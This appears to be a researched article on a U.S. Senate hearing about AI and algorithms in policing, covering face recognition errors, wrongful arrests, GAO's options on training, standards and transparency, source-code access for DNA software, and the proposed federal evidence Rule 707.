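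The second factor is training data. Experts told GAO that developers lacked access to large, representative sets of photographs, which are expensive to collect. One said developers could not use the government's data for training. The third is image quality. A 2019 study that GAO cited found that the size of demographic differences could depend on the system used to take the photographs.

That study also found the smallest demographic differences in the best-performing algorithms, which agrees with NIST's results and supports Howard's claim that these differences are small in the best software. Federal agencies mainly bought these algorithms, but state and local police might not. Even an algorithm with no demographic differences would produce the unequal result in the example above.

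### Wrongful arrests and public trust

Howard's claim about human error is harder to assess for face recognition. She named no case when she made it, and the face recognition chapter of her 2021 report does not describe a wrongful arrest. Nobody mentioned Robert Williams at the hearing, although Gilani begins her article with him. About four years before the hearing, Detroit police arrested Williams, a Black man, after face recognition software wrongly matched him to a photograph from a shop where watches had been stolen. His lawsuit against the city was still in progress when the senators met.

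The software contributed to this arrest by producing the wrong match, and the police contributed by treating an innocent man as the thief. Howard's explanation, that analysts sometimes submit evidence too poor for a reliable result, would put the blame on the person who chose the image. But software that returns a convincing candidate from an unsuitable image is also part of the problem. One case cannot show whether race caused the false match, although research suggests that Williams faced a higher risk.

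Nathan Freed Wessler, one of Williams's lawyers at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), told Gilani that police should not use the technology because of the high risk that it is biased and misidentifies people of colour. He said he had seen hundreds of police departments that were more or less free to experiment with it. Wexler also told the subcommittee that mistaken face recognition results and gunshot alerts had led to several alleged wrongful arrests. Human review does little to reassure these critics, since people were involved in those arrests.

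Aguilar answered that a match is only a lead. Miami police treat it like an anonymous tip, which detectives must corroborate before they arrest anyone. When Cotton asked whether he had ever considered closing tip lines because some tips were wrong, Aguilar said he had not.

The comparison is fair if detectives find evidence that does not depend on the suspect's appearance, such as a phone record or stolen goods. It is less fair if they only show his photograph to a witness. The software selected him because he looks like the person in the image, so a witness may pick him out for the same reason. GAO cited a 2019 Georgetown University report which found that many agencies barred arrests based on a match alone but might not tell investigators clearly what further evidence was enough.

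GAO treats public mistrust as a problem for the police as well as the public, because it can lead to restrictions on a useful tool. Several localities had limited or banned face recognition by 2021. Federal officials told GAO that many people wrongly believed the software worked with little or no human oversight. One law enforcement official said the software merely replaced looking through books of mugshots, although it compares a face with millions of others. People's other objections included the use of social media photographs, the difficulty of getting out of a database and the fear of general surveillance.

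Booker said residents of Black neighbourhoods like his own can feel that police watch and stop them more than other people while failing to solve the crimes committed against them. He said that when he was mayor of Newark, the ACLU opposed his plans for cameras and gunshot detectors, but many residents wanted them on their streets. Aguilar said he had never heard anyone in the communities most affected by gun violence ask for less of this technology.

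## The options for lawmakers and the senators' questions

GAO offered lawmakers three ways to reduce these errors and increase public trust: more training, standards for using the software, and more openness about how it performs and when police use it. In Howard's 2021 report, GAO did not rank these options, test how well they would work, or say whether they would require changes to the law. Senators Laphonza Butler and Cory Booker still called them recommendations. Howard told Butler that GAO tried not to be too prescriptive, though she became more specific as the questions went on.

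### Training

GAO expected training to help before and after a search. Analysts who know the software's limits should submit fewer unusable prints and photographs, and investigators who understand likelihood ratios should stop reading them as the chance of guilt. Training on cognitive bias might also make reviewers more objective, but GAO did not assess whether it does. Awareness of bias may not be enough, since people in one face-matching experiment followed labels that researchers had told them to ignore.

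GAO also suggested standards for certifying analysts. But it noted that small agencies may lack the money or staff to prepare courses, and that because several organisations already develop training, it is not clear which should set the standard.

Booker suggested that uneven training could give local police departments widely different results, and Howard agreed. Booker then asked Aguilar whether attaching standards for analysts to federal technology grants would be too burdensome. Aguilar called the question broad, but said it would be reasonable to require a department to train the people doing the work. A grant condition would give Congress some influence over local police, though not over departments that buy the software with their own money.

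Miami already has rules that such training could teach. One requires detectives to treat a face recognition match like an anonymous tip. According to Gilani's transcript, Aguilar told Cotton that if the software returned seven possible matches, detectives would try to corroborate or rule out each one.

The policy allows five uses: criminal investigations, internal affairs investigations, and identifying people who are cognitively impaired, dead or lawfully detained. Police do not run live searches on people in public places or identify people engaged in constitutionally protected activities. They also do not search with composite sketches or substantively alter a probe photograph, which should rule out edits such as adding open eyes. The department tells defence lawyers when it has used the software. Aguilar said local privacy advocates "absolutely hated" the policy at first, and that the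 department turned several of their objections into rules.

Padilla asked about training at federal agencies. GAO's *Facial Recognition Services* (2023) covered seven agencies in the Justice and Homeland Security departments that used outside face search services without first requiring training. Six of them ran a total of about 60,000 searches before requiring it. At the FBI, only 10 of the 196 staff who had accessed one service had completed face recognition training. Four of the seven agencies also had no face recognition policy or guidance that addressed civil rights and civil liberties. Padilla combined the training and policy findings, describing them as a lack of training on civil liberties.

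He asked Howard whether anything had changed. She said GAO knew of no changes but had not been able to follow up. But the month before, the FBI had adopted a training requirement, and the Justice Department had issued an interim policy covering training, privacy and civil rights.

After the hearing, GAO answered two written questions. The first was how Congress could get state and local police the resources for training. GAO repeated its suggestion of standards for training and certification, and noted that police who search databases other than the FBI's may not be required to have any training. It did not propose a way for small agencies to pay for the training. The second question was which jurisdictions use AI responsibly and could serve as examples. GAO named none because it had not audited local police on their use of AI, and referred the subcommittee to general AI guidance from GAO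 and NIST.

### Standards and testing

Standards could settle questions that police agencies now answer differently, such as how poor a photograph may be and which edits are acceptable. They could also set a minimum accuracy, under realistic police conditions, that software must reach before an agency buys it. In her written statement, Howard mentioned that Congress could get such standards written by creating a federal forensic oversight body, as the National Research Council recommended in 2009, or by giving NIST and other agencies a larger role.

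GAO warned that a standard can take 18 months to a decade to complete and that local governments may be reluctant to follow it. Standards could also make the software too expensive for poorer agencies, which already have the most trouble buying the best products.

Howard went further when Padilla asked what Congress should do. One possibility, she said, was to require an independent third party such as NIST to test any algorithm used in federal law enforcement. Padilla asked whether NIST had the capacity to write guidelines for testing and certification. Howard said GAO had not looked at that directly, but that NIST often sets such standards. A senator then pointed out that someone would still have to decide which algorithms pass. (The transcript attributes this remark to Booker, but the speaker goes on to thank the chair, so it was probably Padilla.)

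Her suggestion would help least where GAO was most worried, among local police who may not be using the best software. Aguilar suggested that Congress could consult NIST's results when it considers funding these technologies, an approach that could reach local police. DNA software would need a new testing programme.

Booker asked whether he should write to the Justice Department about its validation of algorithms. Howard could not vouch for the department's testing, but she said any police use of an algorithm without defensible validation "should set off alarms". She said GAO could examine the department's testing if there was interest, and Booker replied that he was interested.

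Whitehouse asked each witness to name the most promising and the most dangerous use of AI in law enforcement. Howard answered with general traits rather than specific uses. She said the most promising tools learn from reliable, representative data and are used by a well-trained analyst, while the riskiest combine poorly understood data with a user who does not understand the technology.

Aguilar said the greatest threat was the lack of sound policy. Police do not rely on manufacturers to write their rules on driving or deadly force, he said. Wexler's biggest concern was technology that vendors keep secret. She also asked Congress to support tools that look for evidence of innocence, because most paying customers are police and she thought this might lead developers to favour tools that find evidence of guilt.

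### Transparency

GAO's third option covers information about how well software performs and when police use it. For performance, GAO suggested publishing test results in a form non-specialists can follow, identifying the software versions tested, and releasing more photographs for training and testing. However, developers may not want to reveal proprietary information, and sharing photographs of real people raises privacy problems.

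When Butler asked what kinds of transparency were needed, Howard first said people should know where the training data came from, how representative it was, and whether it resembled the evidence police collect. She also wanted them to know how an algorithm had performed under good and poor conditions, so they could decide how much weight to give its results.

Padilla's example of a face generated from DNA was partly about disclosing the use of algorithms. He said the public learned of the 2020 search only in the week of the hearing. Howard said people should know whenever an algorithm was used to collect or assess evidence.

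Disclosure at trial would come too late for many defendants. Booker said that 98% of criminal convictions come from plea bargains, and he worried that prosecutors could use AI evidence to pressure people into pleading guilty. Wexler agreed and added that many defendants cannot afford to challenge the technology. She had told Butler that disclosure could still help overworked public defenders, because when one well-funded office finds a flaw, everyone facing the same software can use that finding.

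Senator Jon Ossoff asked about fake evidence, such as a cloned voice, that someone gives to police to start an investigation. He wanted to know whether the defendant would ever learn about the fake if police then found real evidence and never presented the fake in court. Wexler did not believe current law required disclosure. Ossoff also asked Howard whether detection tools would stay ahead of deepfakes. She said GAO had no direct evidence either way. She added that fraud detection has usually been a step behind, but that GAO had seen no sign of totally undetectable fakes.

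### Source code and trade secrets

Howard and Wexler both favoured independent evaluation, but disagreed about the need to see a program's source code. Howard told Booker that GAO's experts considered access to the code unnecessary, because independent testing "can accomplish many of the same things". GAO had recorded less agreement in 2021. Some groups told it that defendants needed the code to determine whether DNA software was accurate, while several stakeholders thought validation testing was enough to find coding errors.

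In the published text of her testimony, *Statement of Rebecca Wexler* (Wexler, 2024), Wexler proposed that federal grants pay only for systems whose vendors allow independent audits. She called such audits a far more modest and practical solution than requiring all software to be open source.

She also asked Congress to bar trade secret privilege in federal criminal cases, so that vendors could not use it to withhold relevant evidence entirely. Courts could instead protect vendors by issuing a protective order, which limits who may see the material and how they may use it. Anyone who violated the order could face a lawsuit and criminal contempt charges.

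Cotton, who questioned only Aguilar and Wexler, asked why the code mattered if detectives followed up every match and both sides could call expert witnesses. Wexler replied that a flawed result might have biased the person who reviewed it, and that the software might also have listed other candidates, which could help the defence. She thought vendors refused access because scrutiny might expose flaws, while Aguilar imagined they were concerned about intellectual property. Cotton then asked Aguilar whether he had ever known anyone to violate a protective order. He could not think of an example, which supported Wexler's argument.

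As an example of a blocked audit, Wexler cited Cybergenetics, which had refused her group a research licence. Its representatives had testified in court that its DNA software was subject to peer review. Some courts have found the available checks sufficient. In 2022, New York's highest court cited published studies and a free trial that users could run on a known sample. A free trial can reveal obvious faults, but researchers would probably need wider access to test the software on many difficult DNA mixtures.

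She supported reading the code with the example of FST, a DNA program created by New York City's medical examiner. The medical examiner's office withheld the code for years as a trade secret. After a federal judge ordered its disclosure, a defence expert found a function that discarded data from certain calculations without alerting the user. The office had added the function after the state's forensic science commission approved the program, without resubmitting it for approval.

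Testing and code review find different faults. A test on samples from known people can measure how often software is wrong, which nobody can learn from the code alone. But it can reveal a fault only if one of the samples triggers it. Suppose a hidden function affects one sample in 1,000. The probability that a test of *n* randomly chosen samples never triggers it is:

**P(no trigger) = 0.999ⁿ**

This is about 74% for 300 samples and 5% for 3,000.

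Even a sample that triggers the function may not expose it. Testers know who contributed to a DNA sample, but they have no known correct likelihood ratio to compare with the software's output. If the function cut a true contributor's ratio from ten million to one million, the result would still look right. An expert who read the code could find the function and then design samples to measure its effect. Rerunning old samples might also reveal a change between versions. One expert suggested to GAO that laboratories rerun past cases after an upgrade.

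Source code is less informative for face recognition, because a neural network's behaviour depends largely on numbers it learned from photographs. Howard's argument is therefore stronger for face recognition, which NIST tests on a large scale, than for DNA software, where the code contains the statistical model and there are few independent tests.

### After the hearing

Unlike the three options, GAO's 2023 report made ten formal recommendations to named agencies. GAO has marked seven as implemented, including the one on FBI training. In June 2024, Homeland Security Investigations introduced a process to ensure that only trained staff could get accounts with Clearview AI, a face search service. Customs and Border Protection let its two services expire, told staff to stop using such services, and created a training course for anyone who planned to use them in future. The agencies made these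 changes in response to the 2023 report, not Howard's testimony. The three open recommendations are about privacy requirements. Two are for the Justice Department and were still open in January 2026, and the third is for Homeland Security.

The *Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act of 2021* (U.S. Congress, 2021), a bill Wexler cited as a model, would have both set up a federal testing programme and stopped trade secret privileges from blocking defence access to evidence. Rep. Mark Takano had introduced an earlier version in 2019, before both GAO reports (Takano, *Rep. Takano Introduces the Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act*, 2019). He and Dwight Evans reintroduced the bill three weeks after Howard testified (Takano, *Black Box Algorithms’ Use in Criminal Justice System Tackled by Bill*, 2024). The new version would have required NIST to create and maintain testing standards. AGORA, an online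 tracker of AI legislation, now lists it as defunct (*Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act of 2024*, 2024).

The federal judiciary has considered a new rule for AI evidence at trial. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence already requires expert testimony to rest on reliable methods, including any AI the expert uses. Judge Jesse Furman chairs the committee that advises on these rules. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, described a possible gap in which someone who "pressed the button" on a face recognition system could present its output without being an expert. The proposed Rule 707 would apply the same reliability requirements to that output.

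The committee published the proposal for comment in August 2025. Some respondents said there was no problem to solve yet, but the ACLU and the New York City Bar Association said the problem was already occurring, especially in criminal cases. Respondents also disagreed about whether an expert should always have to vouch for the system or whether unbiased validation tests could be enough.

In May 2026, the committee decided not to advance the rule and redrafted it for further study. The new draft would normally require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, and would require advance notice to the other side. It replaces the term "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence", but defines AI so broadly that the rule might still cover DNA software, which Howard did not class as AI. The rule would not apply to a face recognition match that police use only as a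 lead and prosecutors never present at trial.

The committee also declined to publish a separate rule on deepfakes, according to the law firm Baker Botts. That rule would have required a party to prove that its evidence was probably authentic if the other side made an initial showing that AI had fabricated it. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put any version of Rule 707 more than three years away from taking effect.

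The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether either rule was necessary, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project. States had not agreed on a solution either, according to the law professor Jeffrey Bellin's abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026). He argues that existing evidence rules can handle most uses of AI, but that none squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that a chatbot identified the defendant as the perpetrator.
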